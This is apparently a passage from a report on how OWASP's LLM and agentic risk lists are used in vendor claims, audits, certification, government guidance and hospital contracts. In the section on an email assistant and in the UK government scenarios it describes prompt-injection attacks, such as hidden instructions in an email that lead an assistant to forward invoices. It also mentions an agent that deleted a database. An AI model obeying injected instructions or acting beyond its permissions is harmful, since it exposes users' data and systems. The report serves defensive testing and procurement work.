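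Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, groups its attacks by OWASP entry. A developer can select the whole agentic list or a single entry, such as ASI05, and the tool runs the tests filed under it. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* page lists 157 plugins, each a trained model that produces malicious inputs aimed at a particular weakness. The OWASP codes save a developer from choosing among them one by one, but Promptfoo's makers decided which attacks belong under each code, and another tool could file different attacks under the same code.

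Palo Alto Networks, a sponsor of the project, goes through the list's threat classes in its *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* and explains how its product, Prisma AIRS, protects against each. Its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* calls the product "the most comprehensive platform". Palo Alto Networks says that one function, which finds the agents running in a company, supports the entry on supply chains. A company does need to know which agents it has before it can check their components, but an inventory won't reveal that somebody has tampered with a plugin.

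Akto makes the broadest claim on its product page, which advertises more than 4,000 attack probes that "map directly to every risk category" in three OWASP lists. A buyer can't tell from that total how many probes cover each entry or how much they differ from one another. Akto is more careful in its guide to the agentic list, where it warns that none of the lists is "a complete security checklist or a guarantee" of security.

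Sometimes a vendor's page names one list but uses entries from another. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a help page about the company's penetration tests, begins with prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, the first two entries of the LLM Top 10. The tests may be good, but a customer who asked for evidence on ASI01 and ASI02 would have to work out what Aikido had tested.

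Microsoft also offers a free Agent Governance Toolkit, which collects evidence on all ten agentic risks, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an outside assessment, credits Microsoft with publishing its mappings and providing rules that an auditor can inspect, but notes that Microsoft cites no evidence from real use. Outsiders can check the published mappings, which they can't do with most coverage claims.

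### One coverage claim, worked through

To judge a claim of coverage, a buyer needs to know which attacks the tester ran and what counted as a pass. Vendors rarely publish both. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) reports both for a small test based on the 2025 LLM Top 10.

Maiorano wrote 17 attack probes for five of the ten entries and finalised them before the first run. The targets were four small programs that imitated an LLM application. One had no defences. Another had only a filter, which refused any request that matched one of eight suspicious patterns. A third had only usage limits: a cap on the length of replies, a list of permitted models and a maximum of five requests a second. The fourth combined the filter and the limits, required a login to see the application's tools, and removed passwords and personal data from the text.

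A scanner sent the probes and recorded a "finding" whenever a reply showed vulnerable behaviour. One probe could produce several findings, because the scanner tried it at several addresses. A target passed an entry if it produced no findings. Maiorano ran the whole test ten times and got the same counts each time.

| Entry (2025 edition) | Probes | No defences | Filter only | Limits only | All defences |
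|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt injection | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM06 Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| LLM07 System prompt leakage | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM10 Unbounded consumption | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The full set of defences reduced findings from 40 to zero across five OWASP categories, and a marketing department could truthfully report that result. But the filter's patterns included the same phrases and tricks that the probes used, so it was very unlikely to fail.

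In the column for usage limits, the scanner found no successful prompt injections, even though the target had no filter against them and by design they should have succeeded. The likely reason is that the scanner sent requests too fast and the target cut it off. Maiorano identifies this effect for sensitive information disclosure, where the request limit ended a multi-step attack before it reached the leak. An attacker who sent one request a minute would not have hit the limit. A score of zero can therefore mean either that an application is safe or that its request limit cut the test short.

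Maiorano then had a language model reword the attacks without changing their purpose, and tested 300 variants. The filter's block rate fell by 15 percentage points for prompt injection and by 25 for system prompt leakage. The usage limits remained effective because they don't depend on wording. Replacing the imitation model behind the filter with a real one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, made no measurable difference in this setup.

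The other five entries remain untested. Maiorano explains that supply chain weaknesses lie in the records of where software and models came from, and poisoning happens in the training data, so a tester who can only send messages to a finished application can't see either. The same limit applies to every product that claims to cover a whole list by probing a finished application, and for some entries a buyer should ask what the probe could have observed.

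The findings also don't show how many harmless requests the filter would refuse. A filter that rejected every message would also score zero. Three of the five codes already refer to different risks in the 2026 edition.

### The lists as test categories in research

Other researchers have used the entries to organize test results. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) measured how often several of Meta's small Llama models detected attacks in each of the 2025 edition's ten categories. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct detected every prompt injection but none of the attempts to extract the system prompt. The much smaller Llama 3.2 1B detected 50% of the injections and 80% of the extraction attempts.

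The smallest of the three models compared has an average detection rate of 73% across the ten categories, and the largest has 53%. These averages don't establish that smaller models are safer. Every rate is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten prompts per category, so a single prompt could change a rate by ten points. A model that labels nearly everything an attack would also score well on detection, and only a test on harmless prompts could reveal this.

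The smallest model scored 100% on supply chain attacks. If Maiorano is right about where those weaknesses lie, the score shows at most that the model recognised prompts about such attacks, not that its own supply chain is sound. The benchmark gives a score for each of its ten categories, whether or not a prompt can test that risk.

Kumar and colleagues point to a different gap, which is harm without an attacker. In 92 of their 487 records no attacker was involved, as when an agent deletes files by mistake, and 87 of those cases caused real harm. They found that all 1,054 tests in InjecAgent, a well-known test set for agents, begin with an attacker's hidden instruction. A product could pass every test and still wipe a database as the Replit agent did, so even a large library of attacks leaves out part of what the agentic list covers. Kumar and colleagues stress that their registry can't show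 how common such accidents are, because it contains only publicly reported failures.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) suggests a way to turn an entry into a usable test. The tester writes initial prompts for each risk, decides how to vary them by paraphrase, translation or disguise, defines what counts as a violation, and records each prompt, reply and judgement. Maiorano's results strongly support including the variations.

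Testers have to do much of this work themselves because the lists leave it open. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) praises both lists for turning scattered research into "accessible, testable categories", but finds them short on detail about how attacks appear and hard to translate into controls. Cisco had a reason to find fault because it was presenting its own framework, but the criticism is fair and agrees with what OWASP has long said about its web list. In the same month, Hyrum Anderson, a Cisco director who had reviewed the agentic list, called it "a thoroughly validated foundation" in OWASP's press release. Both assessments can be right if the list covers well-chosen subjects but works poorly as a test plan.

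### Why vendors cite a free list, and what buyers get

The simplest reason for vendors to cite the lists is vocabulary, since a vendor that invents its own names for risks has to teach them to every customer. Bargury said in OWASP's release that the agentic list "creates a shared language". The open licence also lets vendors reprint the definitions with attribution, as Microsoft did.

Vendors also cite OWASP to make their own view of the risks more credible, since a small vendor could not assemble hundreds of experts to vouch for it. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic AI*, an article by Airia, which sells AI testing, attributes the list's credibility to its open, community-driven approach and cites "over 600 contributing security experts from 18+ countries". OWASP used the same figures for its LLM project in early 2024, before the agentic initiative existed. Airia attaches them to the LLM list but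 offers them as a reason to trust the agentic one.

Vendors also cite the lists to sell products. Ten days after the new LLM edition appeared, Meiri (2026) explained it in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, a post on the blog of the internet company Akamai, and included Akamai's own firewall for AI among the key points. A new edition gives a vendor a reason to write to its customers, and the vendor can easily present its features as answers to the ten dangers. Sponsors also get publicity from the project, but any company can cite the list for free.

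Shared codes also help buyers. If Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks both use the code ASI06, a customer can compare their answers on memory poisoning and notice when one of them has none. Buyers can also keep their own records in terms that suppliers understand. The AI governance framework of FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, refers to six of the ten entries in the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, so a bank that follows the framework can ask a supplier about those risks by the same names. A small firm without a security team gets a free list of questions that experts from large companies have checked.

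Vendors' answers are harder to compare because each vendor decides for itself what counts as covering an entry. A buyer can make comparison easier by asking each vendor which edition of the list it used, which attacks it ran under each code, what it counted as a pass, and how it did on reworded attacks and harmless requests. Vendors that have done the testing should be able to answer without much trouble.

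## How auditors turn the lists into tests

A buyer who can't compare vendors' claims can ask an auditor to check them. The auditor needs a requirement that a company either meets or fails, evidence to examine, and a threshold for passing. The entries in the LLM Top 10 and the Agentic Top 10 provide none of these, because both lists were written to raise awareness. Several organisations, including another OWASP project, have written their own requirements and matched them to the lists. The most ambitious attempt for AI agents is AIUC-1, a private certification that started in 2025.

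### Who runs AIUC-1 and who does the testing

AIUC-1 belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Its founders came from Anthropic, McKinsey and two AI safety organisations.

The July 2026 release has 51 requirements in force, some of them optional. They cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a company "should" have and, in many cases, others it "may" add. AIUC supplied the text with its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

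A company first decides which of its agents to certify. AIUC's staff then look for gaps in its policies, documents and safeguards and help close them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on cloud security. The alliance says the whole process takes most companies four to eight weeks.

An outside auditor examines the controls. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says this includes the agent's production code, configuration and logs. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, and Sensiba says these involve thousands of adversarial prompts. AIUC then reviews the results and issues the certificate. It repeats the tests every three months, and the auditor returns once a year.

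The auditors are established firms. Schellman was the first to be authorised to audit for AIUC-1, and BSI also audits companies' operational controls for the scheme. Both hold outside accreditation to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the formal standard for managing AI within an organisation, but their accreditation for AIUC-1 comes from AIUC itself.

The certificate is a claim that a particular agent met the standard's criteria. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification does not imply "a guarantee of safety", and that a supplier's certificate can't show whether a bank has configured the product properly. If a bank connects a certified support agent to its payment system, the bank is running a system that AIUC never tested.

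### Who gains from a pass

Security executive Lenny Zeltser makes the main case for caution in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor chooses what to certify and who audits it, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which collected fees from the companies they rated and inflated the ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

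AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. That incentive is weaker if AIUC passes most of its insurance risk to others, so buyers should ask who pays the claims.

AIUC also has a conflict of interest, because it helps vendors close gaps in their safeguards and later tests those safeguards. A poor result would reflect badly on its own advice. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance, and it recommended that banks be free to use any suitable framework. The disclosure is welcome, but having a separate firm do the testing would do more to remove the conflict.

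### What a match in a crosswalk proves

OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), published on 25 May, is a crosswalk between the AIUC-1 certification and the Agentic Top 10, a table that matches the items of one framework to the items of the other. A certified company can look up the agentic risks that its controls address, and someone who starts from OWASP's list can find the relevant controls. The document also identifies eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements, including agent identity, the containment of running agents and proof of where components came from.

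The newsletter Resilient Cyber praises AIUC-1 because every one of its requirements maps back to an existing framework. That can be true even if AIUC-1 has no adequate requirement for some of OWASP's risks. The eight gaps appear only when one starts from OWASP's list and checks each risk against AIUC-1's requirements.

AIUC's July release mentions verifiable identities for agents and sandboxes for running code. But both are among the controls a company "may" adopt, so an agent can presumably earn a certificate without them.

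On 1 September 2026, OWASP's GenAI Security Project also released a much larger table, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*. It maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST and ISO documents, MITRE ATLAS and the EU AI Act. OWASP suggests using it to find controls for a given risk and to look for gaps in coverage.

A match between a risk and a control records somebody's judgement that the two concern the same problem. These matches save a security team from reading 25 frameworks and help an auditor decide what to examine. They are not evidence that a company has put a control in place, let alone that it works.

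Matches can also mislead when people chain them together. Suppose a table links excessive agency to a clause on access control in a general security standard. A company certified to that standard might claim to have dealt with excessive agency, even though its auditor checked only employees' accounts and not what the company's AI assistant could do. A missing match is often more useful, because it shows where the company's existing certificates don't help.

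### Two other routes

OWASP addresses the problem in a separate document, the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. It follows the model of the ASVS, which OWASP recommends for testing web applications. Jim Manico founded the project, and version 1.0 is now its stable release. That version has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, from training data to monitoring, and OWASP describes them as the detailed controls behind both Top 10 lists.

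Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. The first is a baseline for every AI system, the second suits systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and the third is for critical infrastructure and similar uses. OWASP recommends at least the second level for most production systems. A companion wiki lists suggested audit steps, tools and evidence for every requirement.

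Requirement C9.4.3 is much more exact than a Top 10 entry: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An auditor can ask for the schedule and check the dates of the last few changes. But a schedule of once every five years would also meet the requirement, so the auditor still has to judge whether the interval is reasonable.

The Cloud Security Alliance offers a broader framework, the AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains and comes with a 320-question questionnaire, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). It has only four more objectives than the Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025).

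The matrix comes with instructions for auditors, and the set covering companies that build AI applications names OWASP repeatedly. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), an auditor compares the company's development practices with examples such as the "OWASP AI/LLM Top 10" and checks whether the company has documented any exceptions. The auditor also confirms that security testing aligns with standards such as the LLM Top 10. As in the card industry's 2004 rules, OWASP's list is an example, so a company could point to another framework instead.

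The guidelines came out in June 2026 and don't specify an edition. They refer to "insecure output handling", a name OWASP used in 2023 and had already replaced. An auditor would probably recognise the risk under either name. A request to follow the "LLM Top 10" without naming the edition is a bigger problem, because an auditor and a company could use different editions and disagree about which ten risks to test.

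| | AIUC-1 | AISVS 1.0 | AI Controls Matrix 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | A startup that also sells insurance | OWASP volunteers | A nonprofit |
| Size | 51 requirements | 191 requirements at three levels | 247 control objectives |
| Who checks | AIUC and auditors it accredits | Any tester or buyer who adopts it | The company itself or an auditor |
| Result | A certificate for an agent | The tester's own report | A listing in the publisher's registry |

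The registry belongs to STAR, the Cloud Security Alliance's assurance programme. The Alliance says a company needs two things for level 2 of STAR's AI version: an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a questionnaire that has passed an automated scoring system. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, and the company answers the questionnaire itself. A company could apparently reach level 2 without an outsider attacking its product. AIUC-1 includes such attacks, and they are the part of it that buyers of agents should value most.

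### An email assistant, from risk to finding

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads a customer's inbox, summarises the messages and sends replies. An attacker sends the customer an email with a hidden instruction to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. If the assistant forwards them, the attack has combined prompt injection with excessive agency.

AIUC-1 deals with excessive agency mainly in two requirements. B006 calls for safeguards against actions beyond the agent's "intended scope and authorized privileges". D003 calls for safeguards against tool calls that take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions outside the agent's scope.

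As evidence for D003, the company shows the auditor which functions the assistant may call and how the software checks each request. It also shows a limit on use, such as 50 emails an hour, and a log of every call. OWASP's volunteers recommended in 2023 that an assistant ask the user before it sends an email, but in AIUC-1, human approval for sensitive actions is a supplementary control, so the company can leave it out.

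Under requirement D004, a qualified third party must test the agent's tool calls at least once a quarter. The tester might tell the assistant to open another customer's mailbox, delete messages or send 500 emails at once. The report must include the risks tested, the method, the findings and the time taken to fix them, according to myctrl.tools, a website that reproduces the requirement.

Neither D003 nor D004 sets a sample size. The Cloud Security Alliance's section on sandboxes doesn't either, but it gives auditors a fuller procedure. The auditor obtains a complete inventory of AI tools and plugins, checks it against other records such as architecture diagrams, sorts the items by risk and picks a representative sample.

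The choice of sample can decide the result. If the assistant sent 10,000 emails in a quarter, ten of them on an attacker's instructions, an auditor who read 25 at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of the ten. The auditor would have a far better chance by picking out emails that carried attachments to addresses the customer had never used before.

AIUC-1 has no numerical pass mark for these requirements. In a similar example about refunds, AIUC expects the report to record the acceptance criteria, so somebody has to set them for each case. Even a perfect score doesn't prove that an attack never works. If an attack works once in 200 attempts on average and each attempt is independent, a tester who tries it 100 times has a 61% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who sends 500 such emails has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

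The assistant can also pass with every control working as designed. Forwarding the invoices uses an email function the company has approved, with a valid address and well within the hourly limit, and the log records it correctly. If the tester tried only forbidden functions and excessive volumes, the assistant would refuse everything and pass.

A competent tester would also try hidden instructions, and AIUC-1 separately requires quarterly prompt injection tests. But the tester chooses the wording, and Maiorano's experiment showed how much a filter's success can depend on it.

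The requirement also doesn't match the risk. OWASP defines excessive agency by comparing what a model can do with what its task needs, whereas D003 compares the agent's actions with what the company has authorised. If customers only want summaries, the assistant shouldn't be able to send email, yet an auditor can confirm that the company approved the function without asking why.

AIUC came closer to OWASP's definition when it proposed to the Financial Stability Board that an agent have "no greater access than required for its approved task". In its guidelines, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to evaluate whether users can override an agent or confirm its steps in sensitive areas.

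In a useful finding on this assistant, the auditor would report that it can send attachments to any address without confirmation and that two of 40 hidden instructions made it do so. The auditor would also recommend that the company restrict it to known contacts or have it ask the user first. A buyer could act on that finding, whereas a certificate without a report would show only that the assistant passed.

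### Box-ticking or a shared minimum

Critics of compliance schemes worry that companies will do only what the auditor checks. Zeltser says auditors' promises of "fast and easy" work have threatened the credibility of SOC 2, the report on a service company's controls that many software buyers request. Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's requirements on safety and society. The wording supports this, since a company must "implement or document" guardrails to prevent an agent's misuse for cyberattacks, and could choose to only document them, which is much easier.

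Auditors and buyers need something in common to work from. Resilient Cyber complains of "framework sprawl" and welcomes AIUC-1 as an addition to existing frameworks, not a replacement. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard makes a similar case for OWASP's standard, calling it a "practical, testable and vendor-neutral" way to check AI systems. Beard's employer, the assurance firm LRQA, would gain if more companies wanted such checks, but the need is real. Without a shared minimum, a large bank writes its own questionnaire for every supplier, and a small firm probably asks its suppliers nothing.

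The reply is convincing for controls that every agent needs, such as a log of its actions or a list of permitted tools. An auditor can check these in much the same way at any company, and a vendor that lacks them should fail. The reply is less convincing for excessive agency, because the right permissions depend on the agent's purpose. A buyer can reasonably rely on a certificate for the common controls but should ask separately why the agent needs each of its permissions.

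A shared test also carries a risk that grows as more auditors use it. AIUC itself warned the Financial Stability Board that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". If most certified agents have been tested against the same attacks, an attack missing from the test could work against many of them at once.

### Whether audited systems have fewer incidents

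Nobody appears to have published evidence that AI systems audited under any of these schemes have fewer incidents than others. AIUC argues for outside assurance at length in its submission but cites no incident figures. This is partly because AIUC-1 is little more than a year old and version 1.1 of the AI Controls Matrix came out only in June 2026.

Counting incidents wouldn't show whether certification prevents them. Companies that volunteer for an audit probably take more care than others and might have had fewer incidents anyway. They may also keep better logs and so discover more of their incidents. A fair study would compare certified and uncertified agents with similar tasks and permissions, or follow the same agents before and after certification.

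Better records would help. AIUC proposed that financial institutions classify incidents and near misses the same way and note which control prevented or limited the loss. Insurance claims could be even more useful, because policyholders have a financial reason to report their losses. AIUC could publish the number of claims per certified agent, but a comparison would also need figures for similar uncertified agents.

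## How governments and buyers cite the lists

A buyer can hold a supplier to the LLM Top 10 without an auditor's certificate by writing the list into the contract, as the payment card industry did with the web list. Official documents from six countries cite OWASP's work on generative AI, but mostly as further reading or as one example of a list to consult, and they leave readers free to use something else.

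### The first official citation

In July 2023 the US Department of Health and Human Services referred to version 0.5 of the list in an advisory on AI and cybersecurity in health care, according to Infosecurity Magazine. No earlier official citation is known. The magazine also reports that US intelligence services mentioned the list in a research project one day after its official launch.

The department cited a preview, and later the same month the volunteers changed some of the entries and the advice on prompt injection. A hospital that looked up the reference in August would have found a different list from the one the department had read. The mismatch probably did no harm because nobody had to comply with the advisory, but in a contract it could have determined whether a supplier got paid.

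Steve Wilson told the magazine that he wanted the list to become a foundation for regulators and standards bodies. John Sotiropoulos hoped for comments from three public bodies in particular, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In May 2026 the centre co-wrote guidance recommending the project's work.

### What later official documents ask of readers

An official document can cite a list as background reading, a recommendation or a requirement. Readers may ignore background reading, should follow a recommendation unless they have a reason not to, and must follow a requirement.

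The UK Government published its *Generative AI Framework for HMG*, which advises civil servants, in January 2024 and a playbook on all kinds of AI in February 2025. Organisations outside government have a voluntary code of practice, and the UK Government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* explains how to follow it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its equivalent, *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems*, in 2024.

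The most recent document is about AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced it on 1 May.

| Document | Reference to OWASP | Kind of citation |
|---|---|---|
| UK framework, 2024 | "taking account of the OWASP Top 10 security risks for LLMs" | Recommendation |
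| Singapore companion guide, 2024 | "resources such as the MITRE ATLAS database and OWASP Top 10" | Background reading |
| UK playbook, 2025 | "for example, OWASP Top 10 security risks for LLMs or the ATLAS Matrix" | Recommendation, with the list as an example |
| UK guide to the voluntary code | "OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications", in a list of references | Background reading |
| Joint guidance on agents, 2026 | "risk taxonomies for agentic AI systems, such as OWASP GenAI Security Project" | Recommendation, with the project as an example |

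These agencies' citations are better evidence of the list's standing than vendors' citations, because the agencies sell nothing and, as far as their documents show, did not write the list. But none of the five documents sets a penalty for ignoring it. Four also name MITRE's ATLAS, which describes how attackers work, whereas the Top 10 ranks what can go wrong. Despite that difference, a British department could follow the 2025 playbook using ATLAS alone.

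The 2024 UK framework applies the list in the most detail. It uses some of the list's common risks in six government scenarios. In one, someone posts an attachment with hidden instructions in a department's messaging system, and a chatbot that reads it then gives staff links to a malicious website instead of the department's files. The framework rates each scenario for likelihood and impact with OWASP's risk rating method, to which it adds harm to users and misinformation. It rates a successful attack on a public chatbot as highly likely and states that no available defence could be guaranteed to stop one.

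They also advised departments never to let a model's output lead automatically to an irreversible action, such as sending an email or changing a record, and to avoid public chatbots unless they can accept the risk of prompt injection. Departments can check whether they follow the rule on irreversible actions, but not really whether they have "taken account of" ten risks.

By 2025 the list had become an example, much as OWASP's web guidance became one of three examples in the card industry's rules in 2010. This may simply be because the UK Government's playbook covers every kind of AI, while the list covers only language models. When the government intends to bind departments, it uses different language. The playbook says all departments "must" use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form for disclosing the algorithms that help make official decisions, but it puts OWASP's list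 under "practical recommendations".

Singapore's agency describes its companion guide as "community-driven" and "not prescriptive", and both terms also fit the Top 10. Neither document imposes requirements, so the guide's citation does not make the Top 10 mandatory. The citation is also imprecise, because the agency treats OWASP's separate lists for machine learning and language models as one. In June 2026 the agency released an addendum on AI agents, according to Rahmat Lim's *CSA publishes addendum to guidelines and companion guide on securing AI systems* (2026).

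The joint guidance on agents cites five pieces of OWASP's work, including the web Top 10 and the ASVS. The agencies warn that the 2025 LLM Top 10 and ATLAS focus on the weaknesses of language models, so some attacks unique to agents "may not be fully captured or addressed". This is correct about the LLM list, but OWASP had published the Agentic Top 10 to fill this gap five months before the guidance, and the agencies include it in their further reading. They may have drafted the warning before the agentic list came out.

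All five documents are guidance, and binding rules are more likely to appear in tenders and contracts. But companies rarely publish their contracts, and official guidance can't show how often buyers require the list.

### A health industry guide with "must" in it

American hospitals have guidance that comes closer to a requirement, though no government wrote it. The *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide*, published in May 2026, comes from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of private health organisations that advises the US government on threats to the sector. The council's cybersecurity group has almost 500 members, from hospitals to makers of medical devices. Staff from Google, the risk management company Censinet and the hospital group McLaren Health led the work on the guide.

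The council says any organisation that uses language models should "map their security controls against the OWASP Top 10". It defines "should" as a strong recommendation. But for eight of the ten entries it also lists controls that an organisation "must" have, which it defines as a baseline requirement. An appendix gives "required controls" for all ten. For example, if a model's output goes straight into the system that doctors use to order treatment, the hospital needs software to check the output and a person to review it.

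Using the guide is voluntary, but a hospital that adopts it should turn every "must" into an enforceable internal rule. Staff may then have to obey rules organised under OWASP's ten headings. The council wrote the controls under those headings itself, and the hospital's rule would still stand if OWASP dropped the corresponding entry.

The codes are easier to misread because their meaning depends on the edition. The council uses the 2025 numbers without the year, so its "LLM07" is system prompt leakage. A careful reader can work out the edition from the reference list at the back, which names version 2.0. But the guide's model policy for hospitals to copy cites only "OWASP LLM Top 10 / ML Top 10", so a hospital's copy would not identify the edition. The council also pairs the 2025 number for output handling with the risk's 2023 name.

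Three months later OWASP published the 2026 edition, and eight of the ten codes in the hospital guide now refer to different risks. If a hospital following the guide asks a supplier for its evidence on LLM07, it expects to hear how the supplier keeps the developer's instructions secret. A supplier using the current list would instead explain how it stops the product from inventing drug interactions.

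### What suppliers have to show

The council also provides 15 questions for hospitals to ask suppliers of any AI product that handles patient data, and six more for products of medium risk or above. Suppliers must provide evidence of an independent security assessment and say which of its findings they have fixed. They must list their subcontractors, describe how the product fails, and confirm that the hospital can switch it off safely. For the additional questions, they must describe their defences against prompt injection and data poisoning.

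Neither the 21 questions nor the sample contract terms mention OWASP. The terms include notice of updates, the right to postpone or reverse a major change, and a ban on training models with patient data unless the hospital agrees in writing. For critical systems, large hospitals should use the longer questionnaire in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), which covers the process from justifying the purchase to the contract and installation.

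The council therefore uses the list to organise a hospital's own controls and asks suppliers about particular risks by name. This is sensible because a supplier has to describe what it does when asked how it limits prompt injection, but will just say yes if asked whether it follows the OWASP Top 10. Questions that name the risk also still work when a new edition of the list comes out.

The list is still useful for checking that a questionnaire is complete. Neither set of questions covers what actions the product can take on its own or which permissions it has. A buyer who compared the questions with each Top 10 entry would notice that they omit excessive agency, which is now third on the list.

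Buyers of AI agents have a particular reason to ask about permissions, because the law may not cover them. Constantin (2026) reports in The Next Web that, since 11 September, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to report a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. But the act governs products, not how a customer deploys an agent. If a hospital gives a sound product permission to delete records that it only needs to read, the manufacturer has no vulnerability to report. Constantin summarises Wilson's advice for such cases, which includes measures a buyer can write into a contract, such as read-only tools, requests made under the user's own identity, with limited permissions, and human approval for anything hard to reverse.

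OWASP itself publishes two aids for buyers. One is a governance checklist, first published in 2024, for managers deciding whether and how to adopt a language model. It covers threat modelling, an inventory of AI tools already in use, staff training, legal and regulatory questions, and testing. It also advises companies to ask suppliers for outside audits and penetration tests. The checklist helps buyers prepare for a purchase, but it has no pass mark for suppliers.

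The other aid is a set of criteria for choosing a red-teaming provider, a firm or tool that attacks an AI system to test it. Buyers need help because two providers can both report testing all ten entries, even if one ran a stock list of known prompts and the other spent a week on the customer's own application. The GenAI project's sponsors include companies that sell such testing, so a buyer should treat the criteria as a starting point for its own questions.

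### One clause and three editions

Suppose a hospital signs a contract in March 2026 for an AI assistant that summarises referral letters and drafts replies to patients. The supplier delivers it in September. One clause requires the product to be "tested against the OWASP LLM Top 10".

The clause does not specify an edition, so its wording fits any of three lists. The 2025 list was current when the parties signed, and the 2026 list was current when the supplier delivered. The supplier may also have an old test report based on the 2023 list.

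| Edition | Meaning of LLM07 | What a tester would look for |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Insecure plugin design | Plugins that accept unsafe input or have weak access control |
| 2025 | System prompt leakage | Ways for a user to extract the developer's instructions |
| 2026 | Misinformation | Wrong answers that people or other software act on |

A test of plugins doesn't show whether the assistant gets a dosage wrong. A mix-up over LLM03 could be more dangerous. That code meant supply chain risks in 2025 and means excessive agency in 2026. A hospital that reads "LLM03: passed" in an older report could conclude that the tester had checked the assistant's permissions, when the tester had checked only where its components came from.

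Adding the year removes most of the ambiguity in a citation. FINOS, for example, writes "LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage" in its AI governance framework. But a year doesn't always identify a single text. The 2023 edition had versions 1.0 and 1.1, and the volunteers redefined insecure output handling between them.

The clause has other faults that adding a date wouldn't fix. It doesn't say what the supplier must test, so a report on the underlying model might satisfy it, although most of the hospital's risk comes from the records and email that the assistant can reach. One prompt per entry would count as a test. The clause also requires only that somebody test the product, so an assistant that failed on all ten entries would comply.

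### A clause that a supplier can fail

The hospital could replace the clause with five terms. The numbers are only examples.

1. "The List" means the 2026 edition of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. Schedule A contains a copy.
2. The test shall cover the assistant as the hospital will use it, with the same model, instructions, permissions and connections. It shall cover every entry on the List except supply chain (LLM04:2026) and data and model poisoning (LLM05:2026). For those two, the supplier shall state which models, training data and software components the assistant uses and where each came from.
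3. An independent tester whom both parties accept shall choose the attacks and keep them from the supplier until the test is over. The tester shall make at least 300 attempts for each entry, in varied wording and slowly enough to stay within the assistant's usage limits, and shall also send 300 ordinary requests.
4. The assistant passes if no attempt makes it disclose a patient's data to the wrong person or take an action that staff have not approved, and if it handles at least 285 of the ordinary requests correctly. Schedule B sets pass marks for other harms, such as misinformation. The supplier shall give the hospital the results of every test, including failed ones.
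5. A new edition of the List changes nothing in this contract until both parties agree in writing. Within 60 days of a new edition, the supplier shall tell the hospital which risks have changed and what it would cost to test them. The supplier shall repeat the test before any major change to the model or to the assistant's permissions.

The hospital can attach a copy of the list to settle any argument about wording, since OWASP's open licence allows this with credit to the source. The second and third terms draw on Maiorano's experiment. The tester couldn't examine supply chains or training data from outside, rewording weakened the filter, and a request limit hid real weaknesses. The ordinary requests identify an assistant that passes by refusing everything.

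The test uses 300 attempts because, if an attack works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. However, a test this strict will sometimes reject good products. An assistant that succumbs once in 500 attempts has a 45% chance of doing so at least once in 300. The hospital might accept that for leaks of patient data and set a less strict limit for lesser harms.

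The supplier's duty to hand over every result matters for a similar reason. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% passes a single test about 5% of the time, but if the supplier can repeat the test ten times and show only the best result, the assistant's chance of passing rises to about 40%.

Real attacks are seldom independent, because many are variations on one idea. The agencies' joint guidance on agents says that current testing methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and that gaps in them make reliable validation "nearly impossible". A pass under the new clause would still be worth having, but the hospital shouldn't treat it as a reason to give the assistant more permissions.

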